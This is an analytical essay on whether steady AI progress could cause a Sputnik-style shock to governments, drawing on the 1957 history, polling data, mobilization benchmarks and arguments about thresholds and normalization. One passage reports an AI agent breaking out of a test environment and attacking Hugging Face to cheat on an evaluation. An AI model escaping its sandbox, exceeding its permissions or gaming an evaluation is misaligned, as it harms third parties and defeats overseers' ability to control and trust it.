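# Can Gradual AI Progress Produce a Sputnik-Like Shock?

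## What happened after Sputnik, and what would count as a similar shock

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many American politicians and journalists took it as proof that their country had fallen behind a nuclear-armed rival, and within a year the US government had created new agencies and provided new funding for space, military research and science teaching. Artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, improves through frequent commercial releases, most of them public. Could progress of that kind ever shock a government as Sputnik did?

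Commentators have already applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AI events such as AlphaGo's victories at Go and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model in January 2025. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects that people who use the phrase almost always misunderstand the original. The objection is fair, because the documents and polls of the time support only part of the popular version, in which a secret Soviet feat surprised everyone, the public panicked, and the government devoted all its resources to the problem.

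### What was public, and what the government knew

Both countries had announced their satellites two years before Sputnik, for the International Geophysical Year (IGY), an earth science program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and involved nearly 70 countries. In October 1954 the scientific unions behind the IGY called for satellite launches. On 29 July 1955 Eisenhower's press secretary told reporters that the United States would launch a satellite as its contribution to the IGY (Hagerty 1955, *Statement by James C. Hagerty*). The Soviets said soon afterwards that they would launch one too.

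Eisenhower's National Security Council had approved the American satellite that May. According to NASA's history of the period, the unstated aims were to gain the prestige of launching first and to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country, which would later protect reconnaissance satellites. Eisenhower put the first aim at risk by choosing the Navy's Vanguard over the Army's offer to use its existing Redstone rocket. Vanguard was a new rocket that promised better scientific instruments and would not draw on the missile programs, but it was not due to be ready until 1958, a year later than the Army's. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a study of his presidency, an Army rocket based on the Redstone reached an altitude of 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to have placed a satellite in orbit. Its designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders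 not to put a satellite in the nose cone.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) followed the Soviet program closely. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) found repeated warnings in the declassified files. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the agency's director, judged that either country could almost certainly launch a small satellite within three years, and he wanted the United States to go first. A December 1955 intelligence estimate gave 1958 as the year by which the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite, and the March 1957 estimate moved this up to 1957. That April and May, analysts noticed preparations at a Soviet missile site, and the director, Allen Dulles, briefed Eisenhower on them.

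The agency did not have a firm date. On 5 July Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that his analysts lacked the evidence even to say when a launch was probable. Twelve days later the agency received a report that a Soviet scientist had spoken of "this September or October", but as late as 30 September another Soviet scientist was saying that the satellite was still being tested. Ryan and Keeley describe this as the gap between strategic warning, that something is coming or that a rival is able to do it, and tactical warning of the day it will happen. They were writing in the CIA's own journal, where one would expect a favorable verdict on the agency, but they also quote an admission in a 1958 internal review that the CIA had estimated what the Soviets *could* do and had never predicted that they would do it.

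Very few people outside the executive branch knew any of this, though the CIA had briefed a handful of senior members of Congress. After the launch, Ohio congressman William Minshall accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch." Ryan and Keeley think he was almost certainly not among those briefed.

A more threatening event had preceded Sputnik and drawn much less attention. On 21 August 1957 the Soviets flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and on 26 August their news agency announced it. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about the claim, the agency could neither confirm nor deny it. Six weeks after the flight, the same type of rocket, the R-7, launched Sputnik.

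### Nine weeks in the autumn of 1957

Sputnik 1 was a metal sphere 22 inches across, weighing 184 pounds. It circled the earth about every ninety minutes and sent out a beep that receivers on the ground could easily pick up. In his first public statement, Eisenhower said only that the launch was of great scientific interest.

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had argued for years that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, called the satellite further proof and asked for an inquiry. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, started planning his own investigation that same night, according to one of his aides. In *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, Wilkinson read the newspapers and defense magazines of those weeks and found that within 48 hours the press was treating the satellite as evidence of Soviet missile superiority, on the reasoning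 that a rocket that can put an object into orbit can also drop a bomb on Chicago. NASA's monograph on its own origins describes the furor as building more slowly, over several days, while editors and politicians worked out what the launch meant for national security.

On 9 October Eisenhower told 245 reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". The press conference did not go well. He also said that scientists were astonished at Sputnik's weight and that he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles. His best evidence came from U-2 spy plane flights, which had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missile development. He would not disclose the flights, even when Dulles advised him in November to make public that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could cite his evidence openly.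 He told the *New York Times* that Americans had doubted the August missile test and that, with a satellite overhead, only the technically ignorant could doubt it now.

Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November. It weighed more than 1,100 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* attributes the Soviet decision to go ahead with it partly to the American press's outcry over the first Sputnik.

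Four days later Eisenhower spoke to the country from the Oval Office. That day he also received the Gaither report, a secret study of American defenses by a panel that had started work in the spring, before Sputnik. Its contents soon reached reporters. Wilkinson cites *Aviation Week*, which called the findings "grim" and said Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American bomber bases until 1960. On 6 December, Vanguard first tried to launch a satellite. The rocket rose a few feet and exploded in full view of the press. The *Daily Herald* headline the next morning, reprinted by Nebraska Studies, was "Oh, What a Flopnik!"

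The military conclusions people drew from Sputnik were partly wrong. The Soviets had built such a powerful rocket because they had not learned to make small instruments, light alloys or compact warheads. Their warheads did not yet fit in the nose cone, and their guidance systems lagged behind American ones. On 28 December, James Killian, the president's new science adviser, reported to Eisenhower that the United States was probably behind, because it had started later, but that its missile program was making impressive progress.

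### What Washington did, and what it would have done anyway

The United States took some steps within days or weeks. On 8 October Eisenhower asked his outgoing defense secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket for a satellite launch, though the order took a month to reach von Braun's team. In November he appointed Killian as special assistant for science and technology, moved the government's science advisers into the White House, and put one official in charge of all guided missile work. The Army's rocket carried the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

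The lasting institutions came later in 1958. In February the Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, today DARPA) to fund advanced military research. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the law that established the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which was built on an older aeronautics committee and opened on 1 October. The National Defense Education Act followed in September with a crash program to train scientists and engineers. According to Scientific American, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research at universities, nearly tripled from 1958 to 1959.

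Some of this was not caused by Sputnik. The United States had ordered a satellite in 1955, its missile programs already had top priority, and the Gaither panel would have reported that autumn in any case. The clearest effects are the ones Eisenhower did not want. *Eisenhower for Our Time* records that he agreed to raise defense spending to a level he thought unnecessary and to expand the federal role in education despite his discomfort, though he bargained his critics down on both. He probably would not have given way on either in 1958 without the pressure of the previous autumn.

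### What the polls found

The most useful survey was conducted both before and after the launch. About six months before Sputnik, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked a national sample about science and science news on behalf of the National Association of Science Writers. About six months after the launch, it interviewed a probability sample of 1,547 adults. The center's *Satellites, science, and the public* (1959) compares the two sets of results. Several commercial pollsters also asked about Sputnik. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed their results at a Washington seminar in October 1958, and *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, reports his figures.

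| Pollster | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | National samples before and after the launch | People with no knowledge of earth satellites: 54% before the launch, under 10% within a month after it |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | Baltimore | About 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, with little change after the launch |
| Gallup | Sample not described | About half were surprised |
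| Gallup | Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | Sample not described | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |

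Hardly any other story about science can have gone from obscurity to near-universal awareness as quickly as Sputnik, but the public's understanding did not keep up. The Michigan researchers found that almost the only people who saw satellites in a scientific light were those with a college education and courses in science. Opinions of science and scientists, already favorable, hardly changed. In Baltimore, 54 percent could offer no explanation of how the Russians had done it, and another 25 percent attributed it to the Russians trying harder.

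Michael gave no sample sizes for the commercial polls and no dates for most of them. The dates matter because the public mood may have shifted between October and December. The Minnesota poll looks like an early one. Two-thirds of its respondents thought the United States could match Sputnik in a month, but it took almost four, and a Vanguard rocket exploded on television in the meantime. Vanguard's failure may have surprised people who shared that confidence more than Sputnik did, but this is an inference that no poll in Michael's review tested.

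Opinion abroad shifted more clearly. The Globalist cites a Gallup survey in which American prestige had slipped in six of seven foreign cities. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), an informal analysis from 17 October, reported that American standing had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance. It also attributed some of the nervousness in friendly countries to near-hysteria inside the United States.

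### Where the alarm came from

For a long time, historians largely assumed that the public had panicked. *American Heritage* describes Americans reacting "with horror" and insisting on a space program. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, defended Eisenhower's refusal to take extreme measures but faulted him for failing to persuade Americans that all was well, which makes sense only if many of them were frightened. Ryan and Keeley still wrote in 2017 that Americans panicked.

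*Eisenhower for Our Time* contrasts Divine's account with that of Yanek Mieczkowski, who argues that the great majority of Americans felt no deep fear. In his view, "elite voices," above all politicians and journalists, created the crisis. Some of them believed the country was in danger, and others saw that the president had suddenly become vulnerable. The defense industry and scientists joined in because they could expect more contracts and research grants. The Army wanted to launch its own satellite. Von Braun happened to be showing the incoming defense secretary around his arsenal on the night of the Sputnik launch, and he begged for permission to launch one in sixty days. *Time* reported that autumn that the same Democratic Congress that was condemning the administration for skimping on defense had cut some $2 billion from the defense budget over Eisenhower's public objections.

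The polls support Mieczkowski on panic, but they leave more room for Divine's view than one might think. American Heritage cites, as a sign of alarm, a Gallup finding that half of all Americans believed the Soviets were ahead. The Opinion Research Corporation's figure was 49 percent, counting both those who thought the country was dangerously behind and those who expected it to catch up. Its poll also showed that most of the people who thought the Soviets were ahead were not very worried about it. Historians can therefore use much the same data to show either an uneasy public or a calm one.

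Wilkinson takes a position between the two. He thinks the media created and spread much of the crisis, but he also finds real fear among senior officials and in letters to newspapers. He quotes Walter McDougall, who wrote a well-known political history of the space age, as saying that the public learned about space "as if from a rookie professor" who kept a chapter ahead of the class. The government kept most of the missile program secret, so reporters did not know how it was going or how American missiles and satellites were related, and they drew the most natural inference.

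In 1958, Michael proposed a mechanism that fits this evidence better than spontaneous panic or pure manipulation. Officials judged the public mood by the volume and tone of news coverage, while journalists and other "issue makers" assumed the public was far more aroused than it was. Each group took the other's excitement as a sign of what voters felt, so the government acted on a panic that was mostly its own. If there was a trauma, Michael said, "it occurred in Washington". To get a similar reaction from the state, an AI event would have to frighten or suit decision-makers and the people they listen to, but it would not have to frighten most citizens.

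### Five tests for a Sputnik-like shock

The word "shock" covers too much unless one fixes what it means. Taking 1957 as the model, a Sputnik-like shock is an event that passes five tests:

1. It is unexpected. Eisenhower expected a Soviet satellite, while most of Congress, the press and about half of the public did not. What counts is the expectation of the people whose reaction moves policy, and a well-informed minority can see the event coming without preventing a shock.
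2. It is concentrated in days or weeks. A short series of events can qualify, since Sputnik 1, Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard explosion all fell within nine weeks.
3. Non-experts can understand it. Few Americans knew what kept a satellite up. Everyone could grasp that the Russians had one overhead and the United States did not.
4. People read it as a threat to national security or standing. The reading can be mistaken, as it partly was in 1957, and still have its effect.
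5. State action follows that would not otherwise have come then. The education act passes. The American satellite program as such does not, because it was two years old.

The Soviet missile launch of August 1957 shows why the first and fourth tests are not enough. It mattered more militarily than the satellite and surprised the public almost as much. But the only public evidence for it was a Soviet news agency report that the CIA could not confirm, and there was nothing for anyone to see or hear. Six weeks later, the same kind of rocket launched Sputnik, whose broadcasts over American cities convinced people who would never have read a technical assessment.

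Surprise, public alarm and mobilization are distinct, although the usual account of 1957 combines them. Surprise is the gap between what an observer expected and what they learn, so it differs from one person to the next. The CIA's scientific analysts and the editor of *Aviation Week*, for example, had very different expectations before the launch. Public alarm is fear among ordinary citizens. Half of Gallup's respondents were surprised, but only 13 percent of the Opinion Research Corporation's respondents thought the country was dangerously behind. Mobilization is a large, urgent commitment of state money, people and authority to a technology. Regulation or speeches alone do not count. The three can also occur separately. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, was a huge mobilization without public alarm, because the public did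 not know it existed.

### How large a mobilization can get

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) provides a benchmark for the upper end of a government response. It examines how one could tell when a state crash program could achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in every cognitive domain. It uses two precedents, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the program that put astronauts on the Moon. Each took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, at its peak. That share was roughly $80 billion a year in 2020 and would be about $120 billion in a US economy of around $30 trillion, as in the mid-2020s.

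Two other accounts are consistent with this figure. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $2 billion over several years, or about 1 percent of American GDP in 1944, which fits a peak of 0.4 percent in a single year. For Apollo, *Bubbles in Society* (2008) gives peak spending of $2.97 billion in 1966, about two-thirds of NASA's budget. American GDP that year was a little over $800 billion, so Apollo's peak share was just under 0.4 percent.

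Ordinary big science projects cost far less than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. Levin and Maas put the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at about $475 million a year during construction, and the fusion reactor ITER at just under $2 billion, with several countries sharing each bill. The International Space Station cost no more than about $15 billion a year while it was being built. They attribute the difference to strategic urgency, since the engineering challenges were arguably comparable.

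Apollo spending peaked nine years after Sputnik and five years after President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in 1961. In 1962 the program took only 10 percent of NASA's budget. The direct response to Sputnik was a set of new institutions and much smaller sums, and those institutions later allowed governments to spend on Apollo's scale. An AI event could therefore pass the fifth test without prompting spending close to 0.4 percent of GDP. That figure is most useful for judging claims about a "Manhattan Project for AI".

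Levin and Maas also describe how a state might mobilize without a startling public event. They argue that money helps only when a problem has enough "surface area", meaning that engineers can divide it into well-defined parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932, even a large share of American GDP would probably not have bought an atomic bomb by 1935, because the basic physics was missing and nobody could have listed the tasks, as they could by 1942. Levin and Maas call the period when the tasks are known and money can speed up the work the "runway", and an all-out state project to cover it a "runway sprint". A government that became convinced, perhaps by a classified assessment, that AGI had reached this point might start spending at once for fear that a rival had drawn the same conclusion. It could also be mistaken, as Levin and Maas think the US was when its Strategic Computing Initiative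 spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in the belief that the runway was already in view.

### Gradual progress, discontinuities and AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write a contract, debug software or answer a chemistry question. Progress among frontier models is gradual when it stays close to its recent trend, without a jump worth years of earlier progress. Gradual progress can be very fast. If the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling every four months and keeps doubling at that rate, progress is gradual.

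A discontinuity is a jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best models have gained ten points a year on some test, a release that adds eighty points overnight is a discontinuity, because it delivers eight years of improvement. A release that adds twelve points after a year is gradual progress.

By this standard Sputnik 1 was probably not a discontinuity. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told Eisenhower four days after the launch that the Army's Redstone could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The Soviet satellite's weight did surprise American scientists, but rockets on both sides had been climbing higher for a decade, and one was eventually going to reach orbit. This is a threshold effect, in which a small gain in an underlying ability makes a large difference to what one can do with it. A slight improvement to a rocket that falls just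 short of orbital speed can put a beeping satellite over Washington several times a day.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and improve AI systems with little or no human help, has no parallel in rocketry. If it came about, it could change the pace of AI progress, and much of that change could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders saw any product of it.

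## The theoretical argument that gradual progress prevents a shock, and the replies

A skeptic who doubts that AI could ever shock a government as Sputnik did can rest the case on five premises:

1. Each improvement in AI is small, so each surprise is small.
2. People quickly get used to new abilities.
3. Companies sell their systems to everyone, which leaves little to reveal.
4. AI has no finish line, so there is no day on which a country can learn that a rival has crossed it.
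5. AI is a general input to the economy, like electricity. Governments buy such inputs and do not take them over.

Writers on AI have mostly made these points one at a time, often while arguing about something else. Together, the points address most of what makes an event a shock. If progress comes in small steps, people adapt to it, and products are public, nothing that happens will be very unexpected. Without a finish line, the news will come out gradually over years, and non-experts will struggle to tell what it means. A government that sees AI as something to buy will have no reason to mobilize.

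A Sputnik-like shock has to pass all five tests, so the skeptic is right if even one of these premises always holds. But the premises describe what usually happens, and a single exception to all of them would be enough for a shock.

### Small steps look larger to people who were not watching

Premise 1 is easy to accept for someone who follows every release, because if each model is a little better than the last, their expectations never fall far behind. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece critical of Washington's race with China, calls AI a "continuous, evolutionary technology" in which no single threshold gives a decisive advantage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the last few years of progress as rapid but largely steady, though the paper mainly warns that this may change.

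The premise assumes an audience that has watched the steps, and most people have other things to do. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that the capability of the best AI systems, on some measure, doubles every d months. An observer last paid attention g months ago and assumes that capability has doubled every d′ months since then. Actual capability has grown by a factor of 2^(g/d), while the observer expects 2^(g/d′). Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which reality exceeds expectation:

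2^(g(1/d − 1/d′))

Suppose capability doubles every four months, but an observer who last looked two years ago assumes it doubles every seven. (Researchers have measured doubling times close to both figures, over different periods.) Capability has doubled six times, to 64 times its earlier level. The observer expects about three and a half doublings, or 11 times the earlier level, so actual capability is about 6 times what they expect. If the measure is the length of task that a model can complete, someone who remembers one-hour tasks expects 11-hour tasks and finds 64-hour tasks.

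| Months since the observer last looked | Actual growth (doubling every 4 months) | Expected growth (doubling every 7 months) | Reality divided by expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2.4 |
| 24 | 64 times | 11 times | 5.9 |
| 36 | 512 times | 35 times | 14.5 |

With these doubling times, an observer's error doubles about every nine months they go without checking on progress. Someone who assumes that nothing has changed is off by the full figure in the second column.

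But the formula predicts surprise only for people who have stopped watching and also underestimate the pace of progress. An observer who has the right doubling time in mind will not be surprised even after a three-year absence, because d′ equals d and the exponent is zero. The CIA's analysts were in roughly this position in 1957, although they lacked a firm date. An observer who overestimates the pace, perhaps from reading company announcements, will find less progress than he expected when he looks again.

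It also doesn't explain timing. People stop following AI and catch up at different times. One person might catch up when her employer buys a new system, and another when his daughter shows him her homework. Surprises spread out like this would not meet the requirement that a shock be concentrated in days or weeks. For that, something has to make a great many people pay attention at once, as Sputnik did for satellites within a month.

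DeepSeek may have caused a Sputnik-like shock in AI in January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that its model set off talk of a Sputnik moment and a sudden fall in American technology stocks. Later analysis, the paper adds, suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted by naively extrapolating scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as developers use more computing power and data. If that analysis is right, people were surprised even though progress stayed on trend. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who think of AI as a "normal technology", argues that analysts did not expect a Chinese newcomer to catch up so fast because they had not realized how easily AI capabilities spread between countries, possibly because they were thinking of nuclear weapons. People can therefore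 badly misjudge how fast a rival will catch up even when they know how fast the frontier is advancing.

### Small gains that cross a threshold

Following progress closely does not always prevent a shock either. Many important tasks require every step in a long chain to succeed. If a system completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a 32-step task with probability p^32. A simulated cyberattack that testers gave to AI models in 2026 had 32 steps, but the same arithmetic applies to a laboratory procedure or a long programming task.

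| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 9 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27 | Over 99% |

A modest-looking improvement on each step, from 90 to 99 percent reliability, turns a system that almost always fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds. The system has an even chance of finishing when its reliability is just below 98 percent per step.

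The third column shows that how sudden the progress looks depends on what one measures. The average number of completed steps goes from 9 to 15 to 27, which looks steady, but someone who records only whether the attack succeeded sees almost no successes for a long time and then many. Newspapers and Senate committees are likely to see only the successes, because failed attacks are rarely news. The public saw rocket progress the same way in 1957.

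The threshold effect depends heavily on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true. In the extreme case, all 32 steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same piece of knowledge. The chance of finishing is then p, the success rate for a single step, so it rises from 90 to 99 percent with no threshold effect. In a less extreme case, some attempts are easier than others. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 per step, and half are hard, with 0.81. The average is still 0.90, but the system now completes the task 36 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. It already succeeds against most easy targets, so an outsider gets an earlier warning and sees a smaller jump.

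Other departures from the assumption make the jump larger. If a system has a 0.99 chance of success on each of 31 steps but only a 0.10 chance on the remaining step, it completes the task in 7 percent of attempts. If one new skill raises its chance on that step to 0.90, it completes the task in 66 percent. Learning to notice and correct mistakes can have a similar effect. A second, independent try at every step raises a system's success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99, as the last column of the table shows.

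The threshold is also less sharp when attempts are easy to repeat. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In that case the model becomes dangerous well before it looks reliable, and people who wait for it to look reliable will respond too late.

Threshold effects therefore allow a surprise without any break in the underlying trend. Automated AI research would challenge premise 1 in a different way, because it could break the trend itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is mainly about the possibility that AI systems could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which the paper calls a qualitative shift from the steady progress so far. The doubling time, d, would then fall while everyone kept using the old value. In a hypothetical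 case, if d dropped from four months to one just after an observer had measured it correctly, the observer's estimate six months later would be too low by a factor of about 23. Careful attention to past progress would therefore not prevent a surprise if the rate changed.

### Getting used to AI, or ignoring it

The best-known version of premise 2 is in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In writing about AI, "singularity" has long meant the point at which machines surpass people and technological change becomes very hard to predict. Altman thought it had already begun and was much less strange than one might expect. He wrote that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, but soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. In his words, "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," where "table stakes" means the least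 that anyone expects. He compared progress to a smooth curve that seems vertical when one looks ahead and flat when one looks back.

This describes normalization, in which people come to treat a once startling ability as ordinary. Altman also thought expectations would rise as quickly as capabilities. This is a strong claim, equivalent to saying that d′ equals d for most people, and he supported it only with his impression of how he and those around him had reacted. He also had a commercial reason to present the future as manageable.

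His essay includes an exception to the smooth progress it describes. If AI lets researchers do ten years of work in one year or one month, he wrote, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different." People might still adapt, but they would have to do so without the slow series of small advances that made adaptation easy in his examples.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that it is plainly false that most people are used to current AI. Even he had not found the time to learn everything the latest models could do. In his account, busy people pick up a few convenient uses, take those for granted and stop noticing what else is available. They tell themselves they are used to AI so that they can get on with their day.

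People who have got used to AI and people who ignore it look the same from the outside, since both go to work and neither group panics. When something forces them to pay attention, those who know what the systems can do have little left to learn, but those who ignored them have two or three years of progress to take in at once, as in the lower rows of the first table. Altman's premise works only if most of today's calm comes from knowing what the systems can do. Zvi concedes part of it, agreeing that people get used to strange things remarkably quickly, and the same person can be calm both from getting used to AI and from ignoring it.

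Zvi also thinks that neglect explains why there has been so little harm. Models could already enable many more scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks than had occurred, he argued, but most people do not know what is possible and do not act on it when they do. On this view, systems that anyone can buy have unused abilities, and a few people who started using those abilities could cause a sudden change in the world without any new model.

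Altman's examples are also limited because they are things AI does for the user, such as making a diagnosis or writing a computer program. Getting used to them tells us little about how people would react to an attack. Americans in 1957 were familiar with rockets, and many had seen newsreels of the German V-2, but they were not used to a Soviet rocket passing over their houses. Zvi objects more bluntly to the general claim that people adapt, saying that nobody adapts to decapitation. Normalization should make people less surprised by what AI can do, but it does much less to reduce their surprise at who has done it and to whom.

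### Public products and withheld models

Today a U.S. senator, a Russian officer or a Chinese student can buy a subscription and test one of the most capable AI models its maker sells, which no senator could do with a Soviet rocket in 1957. Companies publicize what their models can do because they need customers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that there are hundreds of thousands of AI technologists, most of them in private companies, and that nobody can keep secrets on that scale. Rivals also learn from each other. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year. If all this is right, no country has much to unveil, and premise 3 looks sound.

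The argument that gradual progress prevents a shock fails for the newest models, because companies have them before the public does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance, so their warnings often concern progress "invisible to the public and government." A company can also withhold a model, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did with Mythos in 2026. *AI wars*, a Hindustan Times opinion column from that July, credits the delay with giving responsible organizations time to fix cybersecurity weaknesses the model had exposed.

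Governments can restrict sales too. The German broadcaster DW reported that in mid-2026 OpenAI was being asked to offer its latest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. Premise 3 is weakest for the models that matter most to national security, because their makers and governments have the most reason to limit who can use them.

If progress inside a laboratory is gradual, a model it withholds would probably surprise outsiders only a little. With capability doubling every four months, a model three months ahead of the public frontier is about 1.7 times as capable, and one six months ahead is 2.8 times as capable. Inattention can cause much larger surprises. A withheld model becomes a serious source of shock if the gap between what the laboratory has and what outsiders know is much longer than a few months, if progress inside the laboratory speeds up, or if the extra months happen to take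 the model past a threshold.

The effect of an announcement also depends on who makes it. When an American company announces a powerful model, Americans can take it as evidence that their country is ahead, whereas they took Sputnik as evidence that it was behind. The announcement would look like a threat to national security only if the model's abilities were dangerous no matter who had them, or if the government feared that a rival would soon have them too. Officials might also receive a private briefing before the public hears anything, much as Eisenhower did about the Soviet satellite. They would then have to deal with public surprise that they didn't share.

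### Sputnik was not a finish line either

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case for premise 4. They expect AGI to lack two properties that made the atomic bomb a real milestone. Anyone could tell from the explosion that the bomb worked, and it had an immediate effect, since it helped to end a war and then changed relations between the great powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will be able to say only in retrospect that a given system was AGI. They consider three kinds of definition. The first is based on AI's effect on the world, as in OpenAI's 2018 description of systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That effect depends on how businesses and governments choose to use AI, so a laboratory test of the model cannot measure it. The second is based on whether a system truly understands and reasons, but nobody can see this directly, and machines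 keep passing tests of it without having the abilities the tests were supposed to detect. The third is based on scores on standard tests, which developers learn to raise without necessarily making the model more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think only the effect on the world really matters, and that effect takes years to appear.

The historians of science Martin and Halina had made a similar point years earlier in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They noted that after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of a nuclear weapon, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded, whereas AI researchers did not agree on how they would know. They still disagree about this. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others thought it a marginal improvement at best.

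Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity." An agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, disagreed because the agent had been pursuing a task that humans had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. Others thought the incident was a marketing stunt. Quiroz-Gutierrez took the episode as a sign of how hard it may be to recognize the singularity if it comes.

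This is a good reason not to expect a single "AGI day" that shocks the world, but a much weaker reason to rule out a Sputnik-like shock, because Sputnik was not a finish line. It had no direct military use, and the finish line of the space race, if it had one, was the Moon landing twelve years later. The satellite alarmed people even though they had not agreed on a definition of "mastery of space." Likewise, an AI event could cause a shock without settling whether the system involved was AGI. It would need to be something people can see and understand, such as a power cut caused by a rival's AI system.

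Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument has the same limit. They show that new technologies take decades to spread through an economy because workers need training, companies need to reorganize, and somebody has to design useful products. This makes a sudden *economic* shock unlikely. But Congress acted on Sputnik before satellites had spread much through the economy. The alarm was about what the rocket implied and did not depend on anyone adopting satellites.

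They do allow that there might be "some discontinuities in impact" if AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and they want early warning systems for that reason. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, proposes a different replacement for the single milestone. It suggests that if progress continues to accelerate, a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a more accurate picture. A series gives more opportunities for a shock, but by the fourth or fifth transformation the public may have come to expect the next.

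Part of premise 4 still holds. Nobody could dispute Sputnik's radio signal in 1957, but claims about AI nearly always lead to arguments over whether the system really acted on its own or its maker was exaggerating, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face. Such disputes give officials a reason to wait. An AI event is therefore less likely than Sputnik was to convince everyone in the same week, unless it does damage that nobody can explain away.

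### Electricity, chips and model weights

The last premise is about what governments do. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had just fired, published a long essay on the future of AI. The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI’s Most Dangerous Secrets?* reports that he presented AI as the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb and predicted that "national security forces not seen in half a century will be unleashed." He expected the American government to take charge of AGI research sometime between late 2026 and 2028 and move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site, as it had done with physicists in the 1940s.

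One can accept most of what Aschenbrenner believes about the power of AI and still reject this forecast. Electricity was also very powerful, spread fast and became essential to every modern army, but the American government never gathered the country's electrical engineers at a secret site. The same is true of steel, explosives and computers. Governments buy these things, often without being the largest customer, and protect only the last few steps of production. A foreign power with plenty of electricity still can't build a stealth bomber if it lacks the designs. On this view, AI is a kind of raw material. To make a weapon from it, a government has to add classified data, special tools and knowledge of its own operations, which it already knows how to keep secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls almost the whole production chain.

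Martin and Halina make the same comparison. They write that the electrical grid grew piecemeal in the private sector, amid much disagreement about who should control it, and that its effects were widespread but diffuse. They also note that it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, so the analogy suggests a good deal of government involvement, but not a crash program. The analogy also rather reflects American experience. Britain and France both nationalized their electricity industries after the Second World War, though for economic and political reasons and without any technological shock.

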